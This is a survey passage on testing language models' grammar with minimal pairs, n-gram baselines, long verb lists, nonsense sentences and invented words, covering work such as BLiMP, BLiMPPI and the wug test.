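In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) ran the whole check on a new benchmark of negative polarity items. Most of their sentences come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts in many languages. A program deletes, replaces or re-inflects the word that licenses the polarity item, so that "It suddenly did not seem to matter anymore" becomes "It suddenly did seem to matter anymore". This gives 12,866 pairs in 33 languages, with more varied sentences than templates produce.

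Güven and colleagues trained a 5-gram model for each language. Together the models passed 8,456 pairs, about two thirds, and failed 4,356. The remaining 54 seem to be ties, since the reported shares of ties in Czech, Slovak, Turkish and Persian add up to that number.

| Model | Solvable pairs | Unsolvable pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 92.5% | 79.4% | 13.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 98.9% | 96.1% | 2.8 |
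| Apertus 70B | 97.9% | 94.8% | 3.1 |
| Mean of 12 multilingual models | 94.5% | 87.7% | 6.8 |

The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, and the gap shrank with size in every model family. A model that knew only 5-gram statistics would score about 50% on the unsolvable pairs by guessing. Even the smallest model in the table scored 79.4%, so none of these models relies on 5-gram statistics alone.

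The cause of the gap is less clear. Güven and colleagues found that solvability predicted the models' errors better than any other factor they examined, and they recommend n-gram baselines for all benchmarks of this kind. But the solvable pairs are also easier in other ways. The 5-gram models did worse the further the polarity item was from its licenser (a correlation of −0.62), and so did every neural model. A neural model that did not use n-gram statistics could therefore still show a gap. Comparing solvable and unsolvable pairs at equal distances would help separate the two explanations.

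The averages also give each language equal weight, no matter how few pairs it has. Only one of Hungarian's 13 pairs is unsolvable, and failing it lowered Gemma-3 4B's average on unsolvable pairs by three points.

The 5-gram models had three limitations, which affect how many pairs count as unsolvable:

- **Little text.** Each model learned from about one gigabyte of text, or an equivalent amount in languages that need more bytes to write the same content. Large neural models see vastly more, so they may have met word sequences that the 5-gram model lacked.
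- **Whole words.** In Turkish, "yapmadı" ("did not do") differs from "yaptı" ("did") by a suffix, but a word-level model treats them as two unrelated words. It scored 40.7% on Turkish and 34.1% on Persian, where negation is also part of the verb. These two languages supply more than one in six of all unsolvable pairs, and the multilingual models passed over 92% of them.
- **Sentence length.** Deleting "not" makes the unacceptable sentence one word shorter, and shorter sentences tend to be more probable. In the seven languages with both kinds of pair, the 5-gram models scored 60.0% where the program had deleted the licenser and 71.6% where it had replaced it. For the multilingual models the difference was only 2.3 points.

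All three make the unsolvable group larger than it should be and make a neural model's score on that group look better than it is. Counting word pieces instead of words, and using more text, would show how many of the 4,356 pairs are still unsolvable.

### Faulty pairs

A pair can also be unsolvable because it is mislabelled. If the sentence marked unacceptable is actually acceptable, an n-gram model may well give it the higher probability, and so may a neural model that has learned the grammar perfectly.

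Güven and colleagues asked speakers of 17 languages to review up to 30 pairs each: the ten that the models had got most clearly right, the ten they had got most clearly wrong, and ten chosen at random. In 61 of 638 judgements (9.6%), the reviewer found that the pair did not show the intended contrast. The rate was 30% for English and 20% for German, but at most 7% for languages such as Polish, where the equivalents of "anyone" almost always require negation.

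The program made two systematic errors in English. It marked sentences like "She talks to anyone" as unacceptable, although "anyone" there means "any person at all". It also replaced "without" with "with" before verbs in "-ing", which produced sentences like "They sat there for a short time with saying anything", which is unacceptable whether or not it contains a polarity item. Güven and colleagues removed "anyone" from the English set, restricted the replacement rule, and corrected or discarded the other faulty pairs. Since a third of the sample consisted of the models' worst failures, the share of faulty pairs in the whole benchmark was probably below 9.6%. But for nine other languages, no speaker checked any pairs, and the researchers relied mainly on machine translation.

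For BLiMP, Warstadt and colleagues kept a paradigm if most judges agreed with the intended answer on at least four of the five pairs checked, and only two paradigms failed. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, re-examined the individual judgements for 348 pairs. In 19 of them (5.5%), no more than half of the judges had chosen the intended sentence. For example, judges were evenly split between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from". Such pairs are not necessarily mistakes, because dialects differ and acceptability comes in degrees. But a model that always matched the majority of people would miss most of these 19 pairs, so the last few points below 100% on BLiMP don't measure grammar reliably.

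Newer benchmarks check their items more thoroughly. For the Romanian *BLiMP-RO* (2026), 50 to 56 native speakers judged each item. For the Tatar *TatBLiMP* (2026), a native speaker reviewed each pair and discarded those whose supposedly ungrammatical sentence was grammatical. Annotators for the Russian *RuBLiMP* (2024) had to reject pairs that were implausible, contained two grammatical sentences, failed to isolate the feature in question or differed in more than one way.

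Human checks are slow and expensive, so researchers may want to use a large language model instead. Tang and Qu tested this by asking Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to choose the better sentence in each BLiMP pair. The models caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs that people did not support, whereas a single human judge caught 47%.

The models also rejected good pairs, and these tended to be pairs on which other models score lower. Tang and Qu had Gemini rate each sentence separately and flagged every pair in which the sentence meant to be grammatical was not rated higher. They then tested ten open models on BLiMP and a Quebec French benchmark. Among the pairs that people supported, the open models scored 18.9 points lower on the flagged ones than on the others. Deleting all flagged pairs raised the open models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random.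 Part of this is ordinary difficulty, since the open models also scored 13.7 points lower on pairs that one human judge rejected. Tang and Qu repeated the test on a Dutch benchmark, with the procedure fixed in advance, and found the same result on a smaller scale. They advise sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them.

### What an unsolvable pair leaves open

Even if every n-gram model fails a well-constructed pair, a language model could still pass it by using other shortcuts. The following sentences show what two of these shortcuts predict for agreement.

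| Test pair | "Agree with the most recent noun" | "Agree with the first noun" |
|---|---|---|
| The sisters bake / bakes. | Right | Right |
| The sisters who met Cheryl bake / bakes. | Wrong | Right |
| Near the windows, the sister bakes / bake. | Right | Wrong |
| Near the windows, the sister of the boys bakes / bake. | Wrong | Wrong |

An n-gram model will usually fail the second pair, because "Cheryl bakes" is a more likely sequence than "Cheryl bake", but a model that always makes the verb agree with the first noun will pass it. Only the fourth kind of sentence defeats both shortcuts, and BLiMP's agreement paradigms have nothing like it. A model could still pass this kind with another shortcut, by making the verb agree with the first noun that isn't in a prepositional phrase. With each new kind of sentence, the shortcuts that still work are more complicated and closer to the real rule.

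Polarity items have a shortcut of their own. In BLiMPPI, the program makes the unacceptable sentence by removing or replacing the licenser. A model could pass many of these pairs by expecting a negative word anywhere in a sentence that contains "anymore", at any distance. BLiMP has a paradigm that blocks this shortcut, because both of its sentences contain "not" and "ever":

- Acceptable: "Those turtles that are boring April could not ever break those couches."
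- Unacceptable: "Those turtles that are not boring April could ever break those couches."

In the second sentence, "not" is inside the relative clause, so it cannot license "ever". GPT-2 got 95% of these pairs right, compared with 81% for individual people and 45% for the 5-gram model. GPT-2's score here is better evidence of a structural rule than a high score on pairs where only one sentence has a negation.

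Unsolvable pairs are weakest as evidence against lexical memorisation. An n-gram model does not record that "sisters" and "bake" often occur in the same sentence when other words separate them, but a neural model may well have learned this. It could then pass "The sisters who met Cheryl bake" without any category of number. A second baseline that counts how often each noun and verb share a sentence would catch some of these cases, but it would miss associations that a model learns indirectly, for example from words similar to "sisters".

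## Varying the nouns and verbs in the test sentences

If a model passes "The sisters who met Cheryl bake" only because it has stored an association between "sisters" and "bake", it should do worse with a verb that rarely appeared near "sisters" in its training data. Researchers can test this by keeping the sentence pattern and changing the words. Many agreement tests vary the words very little. In one of Marvin and Linzen's templates, the verb under test is always "like", "hate" or "love". A model that gets those three verbs right scores 100% on that template, even if it gets every other verb wrong.

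### A longer list of verbs

In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) kept the sentence contexts of Marvin and Linzen and of BLiMP but compiled their own list of 3,562 verbs to fill them. They could use only verbs whose two present-tense forms are each a single token in the model's vocabulary, which left 1,265 verbs for GPT-2 and 980 for one version of BERT.

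The usual score for a context *c* and a verb ℓ is 1 if the model gives the correct form ℓ₊ a higher probability than the wrong form ℓ₋, and 0 otherwise. The equally weighted score (EW) is the average of this over the whole list *L*:

$$\text{EW}(c) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} \mathbf{1}\left[P(\ell_+ \mid c) > P(\ell_- \mid c)\right]$$

The model-weighted score (MW) adds up probabilities instead of counting passes:

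$$\text{MW}(c) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell_+ \mid c)}{\sum_{\ell \in L} \left[P(\ell_+ \mid c) + P(\ell_- \mid c)\right]}$$

Newman and colleagues explain the difference with a toy example in which only two verbs, "be" and "exist", can follow "The keys to the cabinet". The probabilities below are one possible set of values for this example.

| Verb | Correct form | Wrong form | Does the model pass? |
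|---|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.6 | is: 0.1 | Yes |
| exist | exist: 0.1 | exists: 0.2 | No |

This model would score 100% on a benchmark that tests only "be". Its EW score is 50% because it gets one of the two verbs right. Its MW score is 70% because the two correct forms have a total probability of 0.7.

EW tests whether the model can apply agreement to any verb, so an obscure verb counts as much as "be". Researchers need it to find out whether a model has an abstract rule. MW measures how often the verb would be right if the model wrote the next word itself, so obscure verbs hardly affect the score. It is the metric to use for finding out whether a model writes grammatical text.

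The results for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, were as follows.

| Sentences | Usual score | EW | MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ("The author laughs") | 100% | 86% | 90% |
| In a clause after a verb like "said" | 89% | 65% | 96% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 96% | 76% | 84% |
| Across an object relative clause | 99% | 89% | 95% |
| BLiMP agreement | 91% | 75% | 82% |

On BLiMP, the share of correct choices falls from 91% with the benchmark's own verbs to 75% with the long list. For one version of BERT, it falls from 90% to 73%. Newman and colleagues conclude that the usual test overestimates how systematically models apply agreement.

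For GPT-2, part of the drop may have nothing to do with agreement. GPT-2 sees only the words before the verb, and "The officer experience" could be the start of "The officer experience is overwhelming", so giving "experience" a high probability there is not a mistake. But this reading isn't possible when a clause separates the subject from the verb, and the score still fell from 99% to 89% in those sentences.

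The errors are concentrated in verbs to which the model gives low probability. In sentences with an object relative clause, BERT's EW score was over 94% for verbs in the top 90% of its probability mass, and under 80% for those in the bottom 0.001%. MW rose from 91% to 97% when Newman and colleagues computed it on only the top 60% of the probability mass. Programs that generate text often exclude unlikely words in this way, which helps explain why models write so few agreement errors.

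MW and EW are not on the same scale, so a difference between them needs careful interpretation. If a model gives the correct form of every verb 60% of the probability and the wrong form 40%, its EW is 100% and its MW is 60%. A real example is the sentence "The senators that the skater ___ are young", where BERT gave the wrong form "like" a higher probability than "likes". The usual score on "like", "hate" and "love" was 67%. But BERT gave the highest probability to the verbs "meet", "encounter", "see" and "face", and it preferred the correct form of all four. Among the forms of these verbs in its ten most probable predictions, the correct ones had 78% of the probability.

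Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, found the same gap between the sentences a system prefers and those it writes in English-German translation. Translation systems almost never replace a noun with "Ding" ("thing"), yet a small system preferred sentences with this error in 5.3% of pairs based on human translations. It did so in only 1.3% of pairs based on machine translations, which are closer to what the system would write. Switching to machine translations also raised the system's accuracy on German subject-verb agreement from 91.4% to 97.9%. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend machine translations for predicting what a system will write, but accept that human-written sentences may reveal more about how it handles unusual input.

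Long verb lists have since become common in research on how models process agreement internally. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up probabilities over about 1,100 verb pairs. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) uses 367 pairs to study Pythia-70M, a small model from 2023. After "The dogs that the cat sees", the model gave the wrong "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005. Such errors were common among improbable verbs and did not occur among probable ones.

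Solinsky and Pakhomov's way of choosing and weighting verbs is useful for other tests too. They left out words that are often nouns, keeping only those that a grammar-tagging program had labelled as verbs in more than 75% of cases, which reduces the "officer experience" problem. They then gave each verb this weight:

$$w(\ell) = \frac{-1}{\ln\left(P(\ell_{\text{sing}}) + P(\ell_{\text{plur}})\right)}$$

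A verb whose two forms together have a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.43, and one with a probability of 0.0001 gets 0.11. A thousandfold drop in probability reduces the weight by only a factor of four. This weighting is a compromise between EW, which ignores how probable each verb is under the model, and MW, in which a few high-probability verbs determine almost all of the score.

### Sentences without meaning

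Even with a longer verb list, the meaning of the rest of the sentence may help the model. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose "bark" over "barks" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed this help in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* by turning real sentences into nonsense. The title alludes to Noam Chomsky's 1957 example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless.

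"Colorless Green Recurrent Networks Dream Hierarchically" (Gulordava et al., 2018) describes a test built from grammatically annotated texts in four languages. The test used sentences in which at least three words separated two words that had to agree. A program made nine nonsense versions of each sentence by replacing every noun, verb, adjective, adverb, name and number with a random word of the same class and grammatical form. It left words such as "the" and "for" in place. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". A model passed this item if it gave "finds" a higher probability than "find".

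The models were LSTMs trained on about 80 million words of Wikipedia text per language. In the table, *T* is the rise above chance on the new material divided by the rise above chance on the familiar material, as defined earlier.

| Language | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | *T* | 5-gram model, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1% | 85.5% | 0.84 | 52.8% |
| Russian | 96.1% | 88.8% | 0.84 | 56.8% |
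| English | 81.0% | 74.1% | 0.78 | 43.4% |
| Hebrew | 94.7% | 80.8% | 0.69 | 61.7% |

The LSTMs kept most of their advantage over chance, so word associations cannot explain most of their success. The 5-gram models scored near chance in three of the languages and below it in English, so using random words also removes most of the help from short word sequences.

The English average is of limited use because it comes from only 41 original sentences in two constructions, and accuracy moved in opposite directions in the two. Replacing words in the sentences lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 68.7% when a clause stood between subject and verb, but raised it from 67.5% to 82.5% when "and" or "or" joined two verbs. The rise occurred because some of the original sentences were ambiguous. For example, "If you have any questions or need/needs" can continue with either form, since "needs" can be a noun.

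Random replacement can break a sentence's grammar as well as its meaning. "It stays the shuttle" gives "stay" an object that it cannot take, so a model may do worse because the sentence is already slightly ungrammatical before the critical word. Nonsense sentences also keep the word order of the originals, so ruling out a surface heuristic such as "agree with the most recent noun" still requires attractors. People find such sentences harder too, although Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, report that people lose less accuracy than models do.

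Wei and colleagues built a cleaner set of test sentences for their BERT experiments. They replaced only the subject and the verb, and used only verbs that can take an object. From 600 Wikipedia sentences, they kept 56 contexts in which only the subject shows whether the verb should be singular or plural. For instance, "The investigation of chaperones has a long history" could become "The cities of chaperones play a long history". With 200 nouns and 336 verbs, each in singular and plural, this gave more than 7.5 million sentences. As a check, one of the researchers chose the verb form for 154 of them and made one mistake.

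BERT's error rate was 3.2% on natural sentences and 16.8% on these nonsense sentences. The loss of clues from meaning probably accounts for only part of the difference. Natural sentences often contain other clues to number, as in "two ... and their dogs". The nonsense sentences also had a wider vocabulary, because Wei and colleagues drew the nouns equally from four frequency bands, the lowest containing words that occur only 100 to 999 times in the training text.

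### Familiar words in unseen pairs

A more direct way to test whether the model relies on stored word pairs is to sort the test sentences by whether the subject and verb ever occurred in the same training sentence. This requires knowing exactly what the training data contained, so Wei and colleagues trained their own BERT on 2.3 billion tokens (words and word pieces) of Wikipedia. They compared it with two simple strategies, one that always chooses the more frequent verb form and one that chooses the form that occurred more often with the subject. The figures are error rates.

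| | Natural, seen pairs | Natural, unseen pairs | Nonsense, seen pairs | Nonsense, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent verb form | 39.1% | 39.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Lookup of subject-verb pairs | 22.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| BERT | 3.3% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.6% |

A lookup table can only guess on unseen pairs. In nonsense sentences, BERT's error rate was two percentage points higher on unseen pairs than on seen ones, which corresponds to a *T* of 0.94. For natural sentences, *T* was 0.88. The remaining gap does not have to come from memorised pairs, since unseen pairs also tend to contain rarer words.

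Chang and Bergen suggest that models may learn many syntactic rules primarily from memorised examples, partly because agreement accuracy varies so much from word to word. The results on unseen pairs are strong evidence against this if it means that models store subject-verb pairs, but the evidence fits well if it means that models must learn each word's number separately.

In this comparison, only the noun-verb pairs were new. Every noun and verb in the nonsense sentences occurred at least 100 times in the training text, so BERT had many chances to learn that "cities" is plural and that "play" goes with plural subjects. The result shows that BERT can combine what it has learned about two familiar words, but it doesn't show how BERT would handle a word that did not appear in its training text.

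Associations between particular words may even help a model find the general rule. Hobbs and McCoy (*Collocational bootstrapping*, 2026) trained very small transformers on artificial sentences such as "the singer by the dancer sings", whose nouns all had the same number. These sentences fit the rule "agree with the subject" and the shortcut "agree with the most recent noun" equally well. The only hint that "singer" is the subject was that some nouns occurred more often with "sings" than others did. Hobbs and McCoy varied the strength of this hint by making the probability of a verb's *r*-th most common subject proportional to 1/*r*^α, and they withheld 10 of the 40 nouns from each verb.

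The models learned the correct rule best at α = 1.4, where the most common subject accounts for about 40% of a verb's uses. At this setting they also did well on subject-verb pairs they had not seen, in sentences where the nearest noun had the wrong number. They did worse when each verb almost always had the same subject, which encourages memorising, and when all subjects were about equally likely, which leaves no word associations to hint at the rule. A language with 40 nouns and 40 verbs can show only that such learning is possible, but Hobbs and McCoy found that the variety of subjects in speech to children falls within the range that worked. A model that has stored word associations may therefore also have learned the rule.

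### How often each verb form occurs

BERT's errors depended much more on the frequency of verb forms than on whether the subject-verb pair was new. Wei and colleagues sorted the nonsense sentences by how often the correct verb form occurred in training compared with the wrong form. When the correct form was at least 16 times as frequent, BERT's error rate was 2.2%. When the wrong form was at least 16 times as frequent, it was 62.5%, which is worse than guessing. For example, "combat", which is also a noun, occurred 102 times as often as "combats".

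Such a comparison cannot show what causes the errors, because a form that is rare compared with its partner is usually also rare overall. Wei and colleagues separated relative from overall frequency by changing the training text. They chose 60 common verbs, deleted every sentence that contained them, put back a controlled number of those sentences, and retrained BERT from scratch.

In the first experiment, both forms of each verb occurred equally often, from 1 to 10,000 times across nine models. Errors fell steadily as this frequency rose. Wei and colleagues estimate that BERT needs between 10 and 100 examples of a verb form to learn whether it is singular or plural. In the second experiment, they fixed the frequency of the correct form at either 100 or 1,000 and varied only the frequency of the other form. Errors on the correct form increased as the other form became more frequent. The added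 sentences made up less than 1% of the training text, so the size of the text is unlikely to explain either result.

The two classifiers described earlier help to explain these errors. Wei and colleagues tested them on subjects and verbs left out of the classifiers' training. In the first experiment, the verb classifier improved as verbs became more frequent, while the subject classifier stayed the same, which suggests that BERT failed on rare verbs mostly because it had not learned their number. In the second experiment, the verb classifier did equally well however frequent the competing form was, which suggests that those errors came from BERT's bias towards the more common form.

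This preference resembles one that models learn very early in training. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested many training snapshots of models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten separately trained copies of each size. At first the models almost always preferred the more frequent verb form, whatever the subject was. They favoured "is" over "are" but "admire" over "admires", because the form without "-s" is more common for ordinary verbs. Roughly between steps 128 and 512, they began to match the verb to the nearest noun. After that, accuracy rose on all types of sentence.

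BERT's trouble with "combats" may be left over from the first stage, though Michaelov and Arnett did not test this. Their results also show why researchers should score singular and plural subjects separately, because a model that always chooses "is" has the same average score as one that guesses.

### Rare and common nouns

A noun's frequency seems to matter far less. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) tested three models (GPT-2 XL, BERT and Transformer-XL) on between 704 and 916 nouns each. They put each noun into ten templates, six for subject-verb agreement and four for reflexive pronouns, and filled the rest of each template at random 500 times. A noun's score was the average difference in log-probability between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in these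 scores, although some nouns were more than 10,000 times as common as others.

The nouns differed in their scores, and a noun that scored high in one template tended to score high in others. The scores of different models were also positively correlated in 24 of 30 comparisons, so the cause probably lies in the text the models were trained on. Yu and colleagues could not identify the cause. They call the result a paradox, because models need very few examples to learn a noun's number and should therefore handle all common nouns equally well.

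The result of Yu and colleagues is compatible with that of Wei and colleagues for several reasons. In an agreement test the noun is given and the model chooses the verb form, so an unbalanced pair like "combat" and "combats" distorts the choice directly, while a noun's frequency can affect only how well the model has learned its number. Yu and colleagues also paired every noun with a random mixture of verbs, so preferences for particular verb forms could not make one noun look better than another. Their score measures the size of the difference, not whether the model passes, so it can stay the same while accuracy changes. Finally, they compared nouns that occur about 100 times with nouns that occur a million times, so if a few dozen examples are enough, all of these nouns were common enough.

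*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of rarer words, supports the last explanation. A large language model wrote its test sentences around words that occur from once to more than 512 times in a given training text. The agreement part changes the noun and keeps the verb, as in "The strategist/strategists analyzes". It also includes some inflected forms that never occur in the training text, although another form of the same word does. The researchers tested 16 models, half trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million.

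| Training text | Word meaning | Choice of word form | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | −31.9 | −19.9 | −12.6 |
| 100 million words | −29.1 | −17.5 | −7.9 |

The figures are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most frequent to the least frequent words. Accuracy fell much less on agreement than on knowledge of meaning, and the drop in agreement was smaller still with more training text. Algayres and colleagues conclude that agreement, unlike the other two abilities, shows no clear correlation with frequency. This holds for the models trained on 100 million words, where the correlation was 0.48 and not statistically significant, but not for those trained on 10 million words, where it was 0.90 and significant. The true effect of frequency may be larger than measured, because the large model that wrote the sentences discarded any it could not solve, and such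 filtering tends to remove difficult items.

### Newer models

The best evidence on current models is White and Arase's rebuilt version of BLiMP, where rarer vocabulary barely lowered accuracy. But they did not sort verbs by how much more common one form is than the other, so their result leaves open whether these models still tend to choose "combat" where the grammar requires "combats".

Nobody seems to have published the other tests on models of this generation. Newman and colleagues' comparison of EW with the usual score goes no further than GPT-2 and its contemporaries, and neither does the work that groups nonsense sentences by verb-form frequency. The closest recent result on nonsense comes from an informal test in *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025), in which GPT-5 and adult volunteers wrote sentences that were meant to be grammatical but as meaningless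 as possible. GPT-5 did as well as the adults. The task requires command of grammar, but a model can avoid verbs it handles badly because it chooses the words. Agreement tests with fixed words prevent this, and the most informative ones for a current model would be nonsense sentences whose correct verb form is much rarer than the wrong one.

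## Introducing words the model has never seen

Nonsense sentences consist of real words, so they cannot show how a model handles a word it has stored nothing about. To test that, researchers have to invent words, a method they took from research on children.

### The wug test

In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, Berko (1958) tested whether young children have rules for forming words or only remember forms they have heard. A child who says "witches" may have memorised the plural, but a child who hears the made-up word "gutch" for the first time and calls two of them "gutches" cannot have memorised that plural.

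Berko made up words that follow the sound patterns of English and drew pictures to go with them. The experimenter showed a child a drawing of a birdlike creature, said "This is a wug", then showed a second one and let the child finish the sentence "There are two ...". Between 80 and 90 children aged four to seven answered most items. Twelve adults also took the test, and their answers defined what counted as correct.

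The regular English plural has three pronunciations: an "s" sound as in "hops", a "z" sound as in "bids", and an extra syllable as in "glasses".

| Plural | Ending | Children who gave it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| glasses (real word) | extra syllable | 91% |
| wugs | "z" | 91% |
| luns | "z" | 86% |
| cras | "z" | 79% |
| tasses | extra syllable | 36% |
| nizzes | extra syllable | 28% |

"Glass" and "tass" differ only in their first sounds, but most children who could say "glasses" could not say "tasses", and 62% said "two tass". A test with real words would not have shown that these children had stored "glasses" without extending its pattern to new words.

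A child can also say "wugs" correctly without knowing the full plural rule. English does not allow an "s" sound after a "g" sound at the end of a word, so a child who knows only that plurals end in an "s" or "z" sound has to use "z". After "lun" or "cra", both sounds are possible (compare "hens" and "hence"), so the child has to know which one marks the plural. The scores on these words are therefore better evidence of a rule than the 91% for "wugs".

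The adults' answers in Berko's study show why researchers need human judgments of the words they invent. Berko included the verb "gling" because most real verbs of that shape are irregular. 75% of the adults gave its past tense as "glang" or "glung", while nearly all the children who answered correctly said "glinged". A researcher who accepted only "glinged" would have marked most of the adults wrong.

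### Writing the new word into the prompt

The simplest way to give a language model a new word is to use it in the prompt. After "Two daxes live in the garden. The daxes near the gate", a model that treats "daxes" as a plural noun should give "are" a higher probability than "is". This requires no training and works with any model that provides probabilities. If a commercial model doesn't provide them, researchers can have it complete the sentence instead.

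The model splits a word it has never seen into familiar pieces (tokens), so "wugs" might become "w" and "ugs". The second piece also ends "bugs", "rugs" and "mugs", and the model may have learned that words with this ending are usually plural. This is fine when testing whether the model recognises plural endings, but the ending reveals the answer when testing whether the model can work out a noun's number from the rest of the sentence. For that test, researchers can use a noun that has the same form in the singular and plural, like "sheep": "Two dax live in the garden. The dax near the gate ...".

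Splitting also affects scoring. If one invented word has two pieces and another has three, the one with three will tend to have a lower probability, whatever the grammar requires. Comparing the probabilities of two real words that follow the invented one, such as "is" and "are", avoids the problem.

A model may also repeat an unusual word only because it has just appeared in the prompt. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described invented languages to five models, without examples of correct output, and had the models write in them. In one task, the words of the language were letter pairs that are rare in English. As controls, the models also wrote an ordinary English story after a prompt that listed the same letter pairs, and another after a prompt without them.

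In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of rare letter pairs was 0% when the prompt left out the list of pairs, 0.2% when it only mentioned them, and 57% when the model had to use them as a language. Seeing the letter pairs explains very little of the 57%. For Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions, Zimmerman and colleagues found no reliable difference between mention and use. These tasks test whether a model can follow a rule described in the prompt, not whether it knows English grammar, but the same control suits an ordinary nonce-word test, where a prompt that mentions "daxes" without using it as a noun should not produce the same answers as one that uses it as a noun.

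### Adding the new word to the vocabulary

The second method gives the invented word a token of its own. Every token in a model's vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Researchers add one embedding for the new word and train only that, leaving all other weights (the model's internal numbers) as they were. With "dax" as a verb, the procedure is as follows:

1. **Reserve a token.** BERT's vocabulary includes 1,000 unused entries that never occurred in its training. In other models, researchers can add an entry.
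2. **Initialise.** Fill the embedding with starting values, for example random numbers.
3. **Freeze.** Block changes to every other weight.
4. **Train.** Show the model "They dax" with the last word hidden, and adjust the embedding so that "dax" becomes a more probable answer.
5. **Add a rival.** Do the same for a noun, "blick", with "The blick".
6. **Test in other frames.** In "I went to a ___", "blick" should be more probable than "dax". In "I ___ with some friends", it should be the other way round.

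In its simplest form, each adjustment in step 4 is

$$e \leftarrow e - \eta\,\nabla_e L, \qquad L = -\log p(\text{dax} \mid \text{They \_\_\_})$$

Here *e* is the embedding of "dax", and *L* is small when the model gives "dax" a high probability. The gradient ∇ shows how *L* changes with each number in *e*, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

The frozen weights contain whatever the model has learned about nouns and verbs. Training changes only the embedding of "dax", so that the model will predict the word after "They". If the model treats "They ___" and "I ___ with some friends" as calling for the same kind of word, "dax" should become more probable in both. BERT uses the same embedding to read a word and to predict it. Some models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, have separate embeddings for reading and predicting, so a test that requires the model to predict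 the new word must train both.

Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, introduced this procedure and applied it to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, two categories at a time. Each new word appeared in one training sentence. The two training sentences in a pair had the same length and the new word in the same position, so position could not reveal the category. The test sentences differed in length from the training sentences.

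In the follow-up *Abstraction via exemplars?*, Misra and Kim (2023) skipped the training. They reduced BERT's embeddings to two dimensions, marked the region occupied by 500 known words of each category, picked random points in each region, and converted these points back into full embeddings. The table compares the two results on Kim and Smolensky's test sentences, where guessing gives 50%.

| Categories | One training sentence per word | Placed among known words, no training |
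|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88.1% | 81% |
| Verb and adjective | 87.3% | 70% |
| Noun and adjective | 83.1% | 80% |
| Verb and adverb | 78.7% | 87% |
| Adjective and adverb | 71.2% | 93% |
| Noun and adverb | 67.3% | 89% |

All six scores in the middle column are significantly above guessing. BERT did worst on adverbs, which Kim and Smolensky counted as a limit on its ability to generalise. But the last column shows that BERT separates adverbs from other words well enough when a new word starts in the right region, so training on a single sentence probably failed to move the word there. A low score after training can therefore reflect a poor method of teaching the word rather than a limit on the model. The last column has a margin of error of 3 to 8 points, so the smaller differences between the columns mean little.

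Kim and Smolensky noted a second limitation, which was how much tuning BERT needed. It reached these scores only after an average of 51 passes over the training sentences, at a learning rate of 5, which is far higher than usual. They contrasted this with English speakers, who can often infer a word's category from a single sentence. However, the number of passes is a poor measure of how fast a model infers a category, because it also depends on how far the new word's random starting point is from the other nouns or verbs.

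Other studies, including Thrush and colleagues (2020) and *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023), test whether what a model learns about a new word in one construction carries over to another.

### Learning the gender of a French noun

A model can learn a grammatical property in one step when it starts from a better position. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024) tested this with French gender in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*. Every French noun is masculine or feminine, usually regardless of its meaning, and articles, adjectives and some pronouns have to agree with it.

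They trained an LSTM and a small transformer on 80 million words of French Wikipedia. To make a new noun, they averaged the embeddings of two nouns with similar meanings and opposite genders, such as "bague" ("ring", feminine) and "bracelet" (masculine). The new noun had a plausible meaning and leaned only weakly towards either gender. They then made a single update from one to ten sentences that showed the noun's gender through one kind of agreement, and tested it on another kind. For instance, a noun that appeared in "j'ai vu la ___" ("I saw the ___", feminine) should be followed by "verte" rather than "vert" ("green").

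The LSTM's accuracy after one learning sentence was as follows.

| Gender shown by | Tested on | Masculine nouns | Feminine nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article ("le/la") | Adjective ("vert/verte") | 96.5% | 82.4% |
| Article ("le/la") | Participle ("fixé/fixée") | 97.5% | 90.6% |
| Adjective | "lequel/laquelle" ("which") | 94.9% | 94.3% |
| Participle | "lequel/laquelle" ("which") | 92.5% | 95.6% |

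These figures average 93%, compared with 96.4% for familiar nouns, which gives a *T* of about 0.93. The LSTM leans towards the masculine in the first two rows, so researchers should report the two genders separately, and do the same for singular and plural subjects. The transformer learned more slowly. With the article as the clue, it reached 98.0% for masculine and 88.6% for feminine nouns after five sentences.

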